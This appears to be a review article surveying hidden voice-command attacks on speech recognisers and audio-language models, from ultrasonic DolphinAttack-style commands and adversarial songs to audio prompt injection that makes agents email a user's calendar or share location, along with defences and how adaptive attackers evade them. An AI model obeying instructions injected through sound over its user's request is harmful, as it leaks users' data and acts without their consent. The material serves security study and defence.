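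Roy and colleagues had already tried to detect attacks by comparing loudness across microphones, but gave it up. The comparison distinguished attacks well until they aimed two synchronised beams at the device from opposite sides, which evened out the difference in loudness. This attack is harder to carry out, but they could imagine two people doing it from either side of a house. EarArray's reasoning is about sound in air, so a command that arrives through a tabletop is a separate problem.

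### Jamming the command

In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose that the phone continuously play a faint high-pitched signal. The signal alone does not affect speech. When an inaudible command arrives, the two mix in the microphone, and the squaring that recovers the attacker's voice also produces lower-frequency interference that garbles it. In tests at half a metre, the jamming blocked more than 98% of attempts with each of three attacks, including DolphinAttack and SurfingAttack, and the phones still responded to normal speech.

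This has an advantage over a detector, which may raise the alarm only after the assistant has acted. But the phone has to make the sound all the time. EarArray objects to an earlier defence of this type because constant ultrasound may cause headaches, nausea or hearing loss, and bothers cats and dogs. SUAD's signal is also slightly below 20,000 hertz, so some children might hear it.

### Are current phones still vulnerable?

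At least some recent phones are vulnerable to inaudible commands. Liu and colleagues also built a stronger version of the tabletop attack, which corrects for the way a table smears the signal, and tested it on six phones. The newest were the Samsung Galaxy S24 and the Huawei Mate X6, both launched in 2024. The median success rate was above 89.8% for waking the assistant and above 82.8% for making it carry out a command. The Galaxy S24 was about as vulnerable as the Galaxy S6 from 2015, so nine years of changes to Samsung's hardware had apparently made little difference.

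The attack worked at least half the time at distances between 1.1 and 1.6 metres on five table materials, including plastic, on which Yan and colleagues had failed. Even at the higher power setting, a wooden board 20 millimetres thick cut the success rate to about a third. The attacker also needs a hidden device and about five seconds of the owner's speech to clone the voice. The system had been trained on recordings made with the same kinds of table as in the tests.

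These results make it likely that many phones sold in 2025 were vulnerable, but they don't show whether models launched since then are. A different amplifier or a curved back can stop an attack, and a buyer can't tell from the specifications whether a phone is vulnerable.

A better assistant won't solve the problem by itself, because DolphinAttack depended mainly on the audio hardware. An audio-language model on the same phone would receive the same altered recording as Siri. The model might detect something odd about the voice, or it might recognize the command more accurately. Researchers have started to test this, and one 2026 benchmark for voice agents includes ultrasonic signals.

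## How can music or noise carry words that only a machine recognises?

Inaudible commands depend on a flaw in the microphone, but other hidden voice commands work even with a perfect one. People and speech recognisers use different parts of the same sound, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

### Why people and recognisers disagree

A typical recogniser of the 2010s cut a recording into slices of about a fiftieth of a second and reduced each slice to a few numbers describing its energy at different pitches. It then matched the numbers to speech sounds, and the speech sounds to words. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) explains that the numbers should preserve what distinguishes one speech sound from another and leave out the rest, such as room echo and the pitch of the voice.

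*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) studied Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that turned each slice of 410 sound measurements into 13 numbers, losing much of the detail. Very many different slices must produce the same 13 numbers, but only some of them sound like speech to a person, so an attacker looks for those that don't.

A loud tone makes quieter tones of similar pitch inaudible to people, and it can go on hiding them for a few hundred milliseconds after it stops. This is called masking, and MP3 files are small partly because the encoder drops the masked sounds. A speech recogniser normally processes them like any others. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters for Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that many research groups used and that Amazon apparently built into the Echo. Kaldi had learned to rely on sounds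 that people cannot hear, so when the researchers removed only inaudible sounds, it got 8.7% of words wrong instead of 5.9%.

Neural networks add another weakness, which adversarial perturbations exploit. Training sets so many parameters that a network can react strongly to tiny changes in its input that are unlike anything in its training data.

### Commands that sound like noise

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), an early study of the gap between human and machine speech recognition, is named after a phrase that Google's assistant used to mistake for "OK Google". The researchers distorted spoken commands to keep the features recognisers use but remove much of what people rely on. The distorted commands they selected all worked on a Samsung phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers in a quiet room. More than 95% of online listeners transcribed the original wake phrase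 perfectly, but at least half of the transcriptions of the distorted version had at least as many errors as the phrase has speech sounds.

Carlini and colleagues repeated the attack in harder conditions, from about three metres away and with recorded background noise. They used an Android phone and an iPhone, both running Google's recogniser.

| Command | Phones, clear speech | Phones, garbled | People, clear speech | People, garbled |
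|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Switch on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call the emergency number | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Garbling the wake phrase clearly worked for the attackers, making it much harder for people to understand but no harder for the phones to recognise. It failed with the emergency call, which nearly every listener still understood, perhaps because the phrase is so familiar to Americans. The researchers had thought that version was unintelligible. Attackers are evidently poor judges of whether their own commands are hidden, so claims that a command is hidden need a listening test.

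For that attack, the team could only submit sounds to Google's recogniser and read the transcripts. They did much better against Sphinx, whose internal workings they knew. When they played one noise-like command from half a metre away, Sphinx recognised it 82 times out of 100, while only one of 377 transcriptions by listeners had the right meaning. When the team put such a command between two ordinary sentences, only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it. However, the command took 32 hours to compute, and the team had fitted it to one loudspeaker in a quiet room. People could also still hear the noise and might wonder where it came from.

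### Commands inside songs and other recordings

A song is less suspicious than noise. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) altered songs to make more than 200 that Kaldi transcribed as commands. The attack failed when they played the added sound without the song, presumably because fragments of the music combine with the added sound to form speech sounds. When they started from silence instead of a song, the result sounded much like somebody speaking the command.

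Kaldi recognised the command every time when the team gave it the altered songs as files. For playback through the air, the team had to alter the songs more heavily. An iPhone recorded them from 1.5 metres away, and Kaldi transcribed the recordings. The success rate ranged from 60% to 96%, depending on the command and the loudspeaker.

None of the 204 people in an online survey could identify a command in either version. Between 15% and 28% noticed something wrong with the files, depending on the kind of music, and about 65% did with the versions made for playback. The playback versions still succeeded because most of the people who noticed something wrong blamed the equipment. About 40% of participants thought the noise came from the loudspeaker or sounded like a radio, and only about 2% thought it came from the song itself.

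In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker could alter almost any recording so that a speech recogniser transcribed it as almost any chosen sentence. They picked ten false transcripts for each of 100 speech recordings, and Mozilla's neural recogniser, DeepSpeech, produced the false transcript in all 1,000 cases. The peak of the added sound was on average 31 decibels below the peak of the recording, or about one thirty-fifth of its height. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences, which took a louder addition, and transcribe nothing while somebody was talking, which was easier than planting words. They did not run a listening test, and none of their altered recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

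Schönherr and colleagues used the model of hearing behind MP3 to put the change where louder sounds would mask it, instead of keeping it equally quiet everywhere. The speech recogniser Kaldi transcribed the planted sentence in up to 98% of cases. In a soundproof room, 22 listeners with headphones got 12.6% of words wrong in both the original and the altered recordings, and nobody made out the planted text. Listeners who could compare the two versions usually rated the original higher, though for one recording of birdsong they could barely tell them apart. The team fed all of these recordings straight into Kaldi and left playback through a loudspeaker for later work.

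In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used masking to attack Lingvo, a neural recogniser from Google. Lingvo transcribed the planted sentence in all 1,000 recordings they tried, but it transcribed only 59% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake. When people heard a single clip, 23% thought a masked attack contained noise, compared with 19% for untouched speech (not a significant difference) and 66% for Carlini and Wagner's earlier method.

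### Unnoticed, robust or universal

An attacker using a hidden command against strangers would want it to go unnoticed, still work when played in a real room, and work on a recogniser whose internal workings are secret. Improving one of these properties usually made another worse. Qin and colleagues measured part of this trade-off by running their recordings through simulated rooms with different echoes.

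| Recording | Intended sentence transcribed exactly in simulated rooms | Listeners who heard noise |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched speech | 31% | 6% |
| Masked change | 0% | 23% |
| Change made to survive echoes | 63% | 100% |
| Both methods combined | 50% | 83% |

(The 23% comes from the separate session in which 19% of listeners also heard noise in untouched speech.)

A loudspeaker and the echo of a room alter a recording far more than a well-hidden perturbation does, so the perturbation has to be larger to survive them. Carlini and Wagner had to make theirs about 10 decibels louder to withstand a little random noise, and about 15 decibels louder to withstand MP3 compression. Yuan and colleagues found that the more noise an altered song could withstand, the less it resembled the original and the more it resembled the spoken command. If an attacker makes the song resistant enough to noise, people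 will hear the command.

Simulated echoes are also easier to overcome than real ones, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings did not fully work through the air. *Imperio* (2019) reports attacks that did work in several real rooms, including some whose acoustics the attackers did not know in advance, and even without a direct line between the loudspeaker and the microphone. But the attacks targeted Kaldi, whose code anyone can study.

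The songs made by Yuan and colleagues worked less predictably on recognisers whose models the team could not access. They tried them on a transcription website and a phone app from iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech company. Two commands always worked, while a third worked 66% of the time on the website and never in the app. One altered song still worked after the team uploaded it to YouTube and played it through a loudspeaker up to half a metre from the phone. None of the songs they tried worked on DeepSpeech. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, write that earlier attacks often depended on knowledge of one model and on particular microphones and loudspeakers. They present an attack designed to need neither.

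Keeping a speech recognition model secret is weak protection against hidden commands. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) summarises an attack called Devil's Whisper, in which the attackers worked out how to alter the audio using a substitute model, then used the method on commercial products. They hid commands in music, played it through loudspeakers, and succeeded with 98% of the commands they tried on Google Home, Google Assistant, Cortana and Alexa. A different volume, distance or brand of loudspeaker could make the attack fail, but that may not matter to an attacker who can choose the conditions or reach enough devices.

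The recognisers in these experiments are now old, and Chen and colleagues have since turned to hiding instructions for audio-language models. But cascades still depend on a recogniser, so defences for recognisers are still relevant to them.

### Forcing the attacker to be heard

Carlini and colleagues tried some of the first defences in 2016. Garbled commands are only just recognisable, so slightly worse sound quality should reduce recognition of them more than of normal speech. When they discarded a random 8% of each recording, the share of garbled sentences that Google's recogniser got right fell from 42% to 27%, while its accuracy on normal speech fell by about one percentage point. Discarding 20% cut the share to 7%, but lowered accuracy on normal speech by 14 points.

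The team also trained a detector that caught 99.8% of garbled commands and rejected 0.2% of normal ones. It caught only 69% of the noise-like commands made for Sphinx, which were not in its training data. Another option was to make the user solve a spoken puzzle before the device acted. Google's recogniser perfectly transcribed more than half of the puzzles from one existing service and more than two thirds from another, so an attacker could have automated the answers.

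Eisenhofer and colleagues accepted that attackers would always find some perturbation that works, and tried to make sure people could hear it. Their system, Dompteur, removes masked sounds and very high and low frequencies before recognition, and the recogniser is trained on recordings filtered in the same way. With the standard filter, it got 6.1% of words wrong, close to ordinary Kaldi's 5.9%.

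An attack that hid everything in the masked sounds now failed completely. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence still beat the standard filter with all 50 recordings of speech, although the added noise was about 5 decibels louder than in a masked attack on ordinary Kaldi. Stricter filters, which removed sounds that people can just about hear, worked better. One reduced the attacker's successes to 2 in 50. The strictest reduced them to none, but it also raised the error rate on normal speech to 7.8%.

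The paper's most prominent result is that attackers had to add 24 decibels more noise. That figure matches the strict filter setting at which only two attacks succeeded, so it describes very few recordings. Music was also harder to protect. With the standard filter, all 50 attempts to hide a command in music succeeded, and the added sound was no louder than in an unmasked attack on ordinary Kaldi. The 355 participants in a listening test could easily distinguish the attacks on Dompteur from normal recordings. This supports the basic idea, but a home device would need a strict filter and would make more mistakes recognising its owner's speech. Dompteur also would not help against inaudible commands, because they have become an ordinary voice in the recording by the time they reach the software.

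### Checking whether the transcript is stable

Other defences alter a recording slightly and transcribe it again. The change should garble a planted sentence but leave the transcript of normal speech nearly the same. Yuan and colleagues tried this on their own songs. Adding noise exposed the songs they had made to be fed in as files, but not the ones they had made to be played aloud, which they had designed to withstand noise. Lowering the number of samples per second cut the attacks' success to 0% for the files and 8% for the songs played aloud, and the recogniser still understood 91% of normal commands.

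*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) proposes a different comparison, in which the detector transcribes the first half of a recording by itself and checks the result against the first half of the full transcript. In normal speech the two agree, but a perturbation computed for the whole recording often stops working when half the recording is removed. The paper reports that defences using simple alterations of the sound failed against attackers who knew about them, but that this check withstood such attackers.

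*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested the detector again, using perturbations designed to give consistent transcripts for different portions of the recording. According to Hussain and colleagues, these perturbations fooled the detector every time and needed very little extra noise. The original tests had used attackers who knew about the defence but did not fully exploit that knowledge.

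Hussain and colleagues designed WaveGuard with this failure in mind. If *C*(*x*) is the transcript of a recording *x*, and *g*(*x*) is an altered copy of the recording, WaveGuard raises the alarm when

*d*(*C*(*x*), *C*(*g*(*x*))) > *t*.

Here *d* is the number of single-character edits that turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, and *t* is a threshold. If "play the next song" becomes "play the next son", *d* is 1/18, or about 0.06, which would fall below a sensible threshold.

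The choice of *g* matters most when the attacker knows about the defence. Simple compression and filtering were easier to defeat. The better methods reduced the recording to a compact description of the speech, based on how people hear or produce it, and rebuilt the sound from that. To defeat them, an attacker needs a single recording that gives the same false sentence before and after rebuilding, but rebuilding destroys much of the fine detail that a perturbation depends on. Hussain and colleagues found that even an attacker with complete knowledge of the system could not easily get past these versions. This is stronger evidence than there was for the 2018 detector, but it comes from the defence's own designers. WaveGuard also flags only recordings whose transcripts change when *g* is applied, so it would accept a clearly spoken order from a television.

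## Do current audio-language models follow instructions hidden in sound?

Many current audio-language models do, at least in tests. Researchers have altered recordings so that a model asked about the recording emails the user's calendar to a stranger. They have also made a commercial phone send out its user's location while the user was asking for something else. The danger in practice depends mostly on how much the attacker has to know about the model and whether the sound has to travel through a room.

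### The first demonstration

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on PandaGPT, an open model that accepted text, pictures and sound. In the paper's scenario, a third party alters a recording and gets it to the user, perhaps as a voice message or on a web page, and the user then asks the chatbot about it. The chatbot doesn't need internet access, because the user supplies the recording. In one example, the user asked PandaGPT to describe a sound and received a phishing message.

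In a second example, the altered recording affected the rest of the conversation. It made PandaGPT begin its reply by writing that it would follow a certain instruction. Chatbots receive their earlier replies as part of the history each time the user writes again, so PandaGPT then followed the instruction in later replies. The recording did not have to contain the instruction as speech, because it only had to make the model write it. When the team instead mixed a spoken command into a recording, PandaGPT did not follow it.

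The attack was a proof of concept. The attackers needed PandaGPT's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its output. They did not try to make the change hard to hear, and the user could read the attacker's instruction in the first reply. The paper reports individual examples instead of success rates.

Three larger studies have since tested such attacks. Chen and colleagues developed AudioHijack, which hides instructions in recordings. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) tested noise played through the air, and *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested commands added while a user was speaking. Their success rates are hard to compare because the studies counted different things.

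| | Chen and colleagues | Sadasivan and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the sound arrived | As a file | As a file, and through the air | Mixed on a computer, with smaller tests through the air |
| What the attacker needed | The weights of the model or a close relative | The model's weights | No access to the model's workings |
| What they tested | 13 open models and three commercial services | One open model | 11 models and one commercial phone |
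| What counted as success | The model misbehaved as planned | The model wrote an exact phrase | The model's reply and tool calls followed the attacker's command |

### Instructions hidden in a recording

The attacker in AudioHijack can alter a recording but cannot see or change the user's request. Chen and colleagues chose ten replies that an attacker might want. Some were fairly harmless, such as claiming that the recording was empty, and others spread false information or passed on a phishing link. The team tried to get each reply from all 13 models, using 100 user requests that they had not used to prepare the attack, for a total of 13,000 trials. Average success rates ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the type of misbehaviour.

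SpeechGPT was the only model that mostly resisted, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. It sorts all sound into just 1,000 units, while two similarly designed models use more than 16,300. The team thinks this leaves an attacker fewer ways to steer it. Sorting sound so coarsely probably also loses details the user would want the model to pick up, so this is not an attractive defence.

Three of the models could use tools, and the team gave them web search, a file downloader, a calendar and email. Altered recordings made the models run an unwanted search or download a file in 78% to 100% of trials. A harder attack required the model to look up the user's calendar and then email it to the attacker. This worked 95% of the time on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before it sent an email.

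The paper's headline average success rates of 79% to 96% cover all the types of misbehaviour, but both ends of the range come from these three models. On average, the calendar attack succeeded 79% of the time and one version of the web search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

Voxtral-Mini's question worked as an action gate, much like Alexa's request for a "yes" before placing an order. But whether the question appeared depended on the model the attacker was trying to control, and in most trials the email went out anyway. Separate software could hold every email until the user confirmed it, whatever the model did.

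The attack was less reliable on long recordings. The team altered 15 seconds of a longer recording and tried it on the smallest model, Gemma-3n. The attack succeeded 97% of the time when the recording lasted one minute, but 58% when it lasted ten. Altering 30 seconds instead raised the ten-minute success rate to 89%. The team did not test recordings longer than ten minutes, though many meetings are longer.

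It is less clear whether a user would hear anything wrong. The altered recordings are meant to sound as if they were recorded in a slightly echoey room. Chen and colleagues call the changes highly imperceptible, but they based this on computed measures of similarity, without having people listen. For their own method, they compared each altered recording with a copy of the original that had ordinary echo added, so the measures don't capture the difference made by the echo itself. Most people probably wouldn't be suspicious of a little echo in a voice message.

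### Commercial services from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer to developers as online services, and the success rates were lower.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
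| Passing on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These figures somewhat overstate the attack's success rate, because the team sent only recordings that had already worked on their own copies of the models. The table therefore shows how often those recordings also worked on a commercial service. An attacker could select recordings in the same way, but only with a similar model to test them on.

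For the first two services, the team had developed the attack on open versions of the same models. For Voxtral Small, they reused the recordings made for Voxtral Mini. The attack still worked fairly often, seemingly because the two models share an audio encoder, the part that converts sound into a form the language model can use, even though their language models differ. Attacks generally don't transfer between models with different encoders. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports that perturbations made for one model largely failed on models with a different design, and Chen and colleagues say that their method does not yet transfer well between model families. The results from Chen and colleagues therefore don't show that AudioHijack would work on ChatGPT or Gemini.

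However, companies sometimes build an open encoder into a product whose other parts are secret. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes an attack that needs access only to the encoder, so these products are easier to attack than they may look.

The team told Microsoft and Mistral about the problem before publishing. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft said that the research helps people understand how resilient models are, and that developers can add safeguards in their own applications. Mistral did not respond. Microsoft's answer leaves much of the work to its customers, who may not know that a recording can carry hidden instructions.

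### Can the model or its provider detect the attack?

Chen and colleagues tried several defences, most of which had little success. They first added a warning to the prompt that explained the attack, gave examples and told Voxtral-Mini to ignore injected instructions. For most types of misbehaviour, this lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points. The warning worked better against refusals and phishing links.

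They also had the model check whether its reply matched what the user had asked for. This caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of normal replies. The check worked best when the reply was openly malicious. It caught almost none of the attacks that made the model refuse to help or claim that it couldn't hear, presumably because such replies are sometimes legitimate.

Another defence hid parts of the recording from the model to see how much its output changed. Given one clean and one altered recording, this detector would rate the altered one as more suspicious 71% to 85% of the time, depending on how much of the sound it hid. At the setting where it missed attacks and wrongly flagged clean recordings at the same rate, that rate was between 21% and 36%.

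WaveGuard did even worse. It normally compares two transcripts, but an audio-language model writes a reply, so the team compared the model's probabilities for its next words instead. In the same one-against-one comparison, this version was right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The alterations they tried included a method of rebuilding speech that had been among the more robust choices for recognisers. A defence that works for a cascade may therefore fail for an audio-language model.

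The best detector was a simple classifier trained on patterns in the model's attention, which is the weight the model gives each part of its input as it writes each word. Successful attacks shifted attention away from the user's request and towards the recording. The classifier caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

The team then weakened this effect on attention, as an attacker who knew about the detector might do. The detector then caught only 69% of attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. If half the recordings in the test were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of clean recordings before the change and about 8% after it. A company that checks thousands of ordinary recordings a day would struggle to handle that many false alarms. The detector also needs access to the model's internals,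 which a developer who uses the model through an online service normally doesn't have.

### Noise in a shared room

Sadasivan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Maryland, studied an attacker who plays noise in a public place and affects other people's devices. They used Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, with full access to its weights.

Researchers made short bursts of noise that caused an audio-language model to write its wake phrase, alone or followed by a command to delete calendar events or send money. When they gave the model the noise as a file, it wrote the exact phrase every time. They also played a burst from a laptop, recorded it on a phone and gave the model the recording. This worked in all ten attempts when they had made the noise robust to the distortions of a loudspeaker and microphone, but never when they had not.

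In these tests, Qwen2-Audio only wrote out commands. It had no calendar or bank account to act on, and nobody was talking while the noise played. The researchers acknowledge that they also left out separate wake-word detectors and passwords for payments. Their result shows that noise played through the air can still make the model produce an attacker's chosen words, which is the first step of such an attack.

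They also played noise over other people's speech to make the model useless to those people. In a test on 2,000 clips, they mixed the noise and speech on a computer. The noise changed about 55 words for every 100 in the model's normal transcript, compared with 21 for random noise of similar strength. At a tenth of that strength, the gap narrowed to 28 words against 21. The effect varied widely from clip to clip.

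The noise still disrupted transcription when played aloud next to recorded speech. In one case, the sentence "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" became "Peter, look at the front of this dino." This attack needs no tools and no particular command, and it could affect anyone nearby using the same model. But the evidence that it works in a real room comes from 25 speech clips and one phone.

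Telling Qwen2-Audio in its system prompt to ignore background noise barely helped. The attack that produced the wake phrase still worked every time, and the other attack became only slightly weaker. The model may have been unable to follow the instruction because doing so requires identifying which sounds are background, and the attack made it treat noise as words.

Simple processing of the sound worked better. Speeding up or slowing down the phone recording by 20% stopped the attack, though it still worked from the original file. The most effective defence was to compress the sound with a neural codec, a program that stores audio compactly and then rebuilds it. This blocked every attack played through the air and nearly every attack in a file.

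Attackers have adapted, as Sadasivan and colleagues expected. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (May 2026) presents an attack designed around this kind of compression and concludes that compression is better seen as a weakness than a defence.

### Commands spoken over the user

Liu and colleagues considered an attacker who knows nothing about the model's internals and adds a command while the user is speaking. Their benchmark, AudioAgentSecurity, contains 2,160 attack recordings covering eight situations, from smart homes to financial tasks. They tested 11 models with more than 50 simulated tools. Another language model, Qwen-Max, helped judge whether the reply and tool calls followed the attacker's command or the user's.

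Some commands were inaudible, some were audible but hard to recognise as speech, and some were spoken in a way the user might not understand, such as in a foreign language. The average success rate was 49% across the 11 models and 69% for Gemini 3 Pro, the most vulnerable. The rate varied widely between types of command.

| Type of command | Success, all 11 models | Success, Gemini 3 Pro | User's own request completed, Gemini 3 Pro |
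|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 93% |
| Ultrasonic, as in DolphinAttack | 82% | 92% | 23% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 91% | 27% |
| Very high-pitched | 71% | 87% | 51% |
| Dialect | 56% | 71% | 49% |
| Disguised as noise | 49% | 74% | 29% |
| Speeded up | 42% | 79% | 43% |
| Whispered | 6% | 16% | 36% |

The last two columns often add up to more than 100%, so Gemini 3 Pro must sometimes have followed both people's instructions in the same trial. With very high-pitched commands, it did so in more than a third of the trials. A user who gets the weather forecast they asked for has little reason to check what else the agent did.

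Even when a model didn't follow the hidden command, the attack could still keep it from doing what the user asked. Gemini 3 Pro rarely followed whispered commands, but it completed only 36% of user requests when a whispered command was present. The more of the user's speech the attack covered, the less often the models did what the user wanted.

Liu and colleagues warn that a simulated tool call doesn't prove that a real product would take the same dangerous action. A bank may ask for a password, and a phone may ask for permission. They also note that the judging model can misclassify what an agent was trying to do. They mixed the sounds for the main test on a computer, so the rates for ultrasonic commands don't reflect how a real microphone would have responded.

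Smaller tests through the air support the main result, but success depended heavily on the loudspeaker's position. With the loudspeaker half a metre away, the average success rate was 69% from straight ahead and 28% from the side. Foreign-language commands worked better over distance than inaudible ones. In tests on three further models at two, three, four and five metres, the foreign-language commands worked in 10 of the 12 cases. The team presents these as individual cases, too few to give a reliable rate.

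### Would anyone nearby notice?

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues tested their attacks on people. Twenty volunteers from their laboratory, aged 20 to 40 and with normal hearing, asked a Doubao AI Smartphone, whose assistant can operate other apps, to check the weather and plan a route. While the volunteers spoke, the team played commands from all three groups without telling them when or in what form. Each volunteer completed 30 trials.

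Inaudible commands were the best hidden. Few volunteers noticed them, and the phone carried out about 60%. Commands that sounded like noise also worked often, but many volunteers noticed them. When the command was in dialect or another language, people tended to hear a voice but not understand the command. This helps the attacker only if nobody nearby speaks the language, and even then the unexplained voice might make a user look at the screen.

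In a separate demonstration in an office, the phone turned on live location sharing and texted the link to the attacker. The paper describes the office as noisy in one passage and quiet in another, so it is unclear how demanding the test was. The demonstration still shows a product on the market doing something harmful, which tests with simulated tools could not show. The team reported its findings to the makers of Doubao and Qwen but does not claim that either company has confirmed or fixed the problem.

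One phone and 20 young volunteers are too few to show how often such attacks would go unnoticed elsewhere. The volunteers also knew they were in an experiment, so they may have listened more carefully than someone walking down a street.

### Are newer models safer?

Newer systems have replaced many of the models in these studies. Liu and colleagues tested a preview of Gemini 3 Pro and an audio version of GPT-4o. By September 2026, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) were testing Gemini 3.8 Live and GPT-Live in *VAmoS Part Deux*. The three attack studies included neither of those systems, so their success rates don't apply directly to the voice agents that most people use now.

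Better models won't necessarily be safer. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that perceives audio more accurately is more likely to pick up a disguised command. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the fewest injected commands, at 27%, but it also completed only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed far more ordinary requests but also followed far more injected commands. Qwen3-Omni-Flash completed the most ordinary requests, at 93.5%, and followed 45% of injected commands, slightly below the average, so a model can apparently handle ordinary requests well without being as vulnerable as Gemini 3 Pro.

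The newer *Render Before Reading* (September 2026) reports more encouraging results. It compared malicious instructions in text with the same instructions read aloud by a synthetic voice. GPT-Audio-Mini followed 27.3% of them in text but only 1.3% in speech, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus followed 50.5% in text and 15.8% in speech. Both models still understood the recordings well enough to do the user's task.

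These rates are much lower than those Liu and colleagues found, probably because the setting was easier for the model. Only the outside material arrived as sound, so the voice in the recording could not be the user's. In their tests, the user and the attacker spoke at the same time in one recording, and the model had to work out which of them to obey. The low rates also cover only instructions that anyone could hear. A recording like those made for AudioHijack pushes the model towards a particular reply, so a model that has learned to distrust spoken instructions might still give that reply.

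Researchers have also begun to train models against injected sound. *Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no successful attacks on its benchmark. Liu and colleagues instead propose separating overlapping voices before the agent acts.

Current commercial agents have trouble with background sound even when nobody is attacking them. Meyer and colleagues tested 14 voice systems on simulated calls to an electricity company, in which the caller made several requests about bills and payments. Playing a television in the background cut the share of calls completed correctly from 38.7% to 8.6%. The test did not include hidden commands, but it suggests that newer agents still have difficulty following one voice and ignoring another.

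## Can silence or plain noise put words into an agent's input?

Yes, and it happens without an attacker. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, often writes words when nobody has spoken. Researchers have given it the sounds of a jackhammer, an idling engine and frying food, and it returned "thank you", "so" and "you". Many systems also treat a pause as a sign that the user has finished, so they may act on half a sentence.

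### Why a recogniser fills a silence

Whisper consists of an encoder, which turns the sound into numbers, and a decoder, which writes the transcript one piece at a time. The decoder works like a language model that can also consult the sound. At each step it estimates

*P*(next word | words so far, sound).

When someone speaks clearly, the sound largely determines the transcript. Silence and noise contain little evidence for any word, so the model's estimate of the next word moves towards *P*(next word | words so far), a guess based on how text usually continues. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that the decoder learned to write fluent text. It can produce an empty transcript only by ending it before writing any words, which it does badly.

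Given silence, Whisper often outputs "thanks for watching" or a credit to a subtitling community. These guesses reflect the training data, which covers 680,000 hours of recordings and includes video transcripts.

Some other designs are much less prone to this. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) gave 8,732 clips of city noise to Whisper large-v3 and to Conformer-CTC, which labels each short slice of sound and can label a slice as blank. Whisper produced output for 99.97% of the clips and Conformer-CTC for 13.52%.

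In a cascade, the agent's language model receives only the transcript, where an invented sentence looks like any other. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could find the inventions in transcripts of company earnings calls. Measuring how natural the text looked was not much better than guessing, because the inventions were often short and fluent. The best detector, which examined Whisper's internal state, caught 58.5% of them, and only 53.9% of its alarms were correct.

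### How often it happens

In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview recordings through Whisper in spring 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text in 1.4% of the recordings. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added instructions for mixing softened butter in a bowl.

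The rate of invented text was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Stretches without speech took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia, compared with 15% for the others, and recordings with more of these gaps were more likely to contain invented text. People who need time to find their words are therefore more likely to be affected.

The true rate was probably higher, because the team looked for differences between two runs and so missed any invention that came out the same both times. By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 affected recordings still produced inventions. Services from five other companies produced none on those recordings. The team concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI, but it had selected the recordings because Whisper failed on them, which made them a poor test for other recognisers' failures. *HALAS*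 later found inventions by all seven recognisers it tested, including three from Nvidia, in 21% to 44% of the clips. It deliberately used difficult clips, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

Recordings with no speech cause far more trouble. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, silence and everyday sounds, after removing speech, singing and music. Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of them. In a smaller test, the rate was 52% for one-second clips, 12% for ten-second clips and 62% for thirty-second clips, and the same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

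Zolkepli's September 2026 measurements are higher. Large-v3 output words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone (the faint background sound of a quiet room), 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. Some of the music may contain singing. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three figures rise to 100%.

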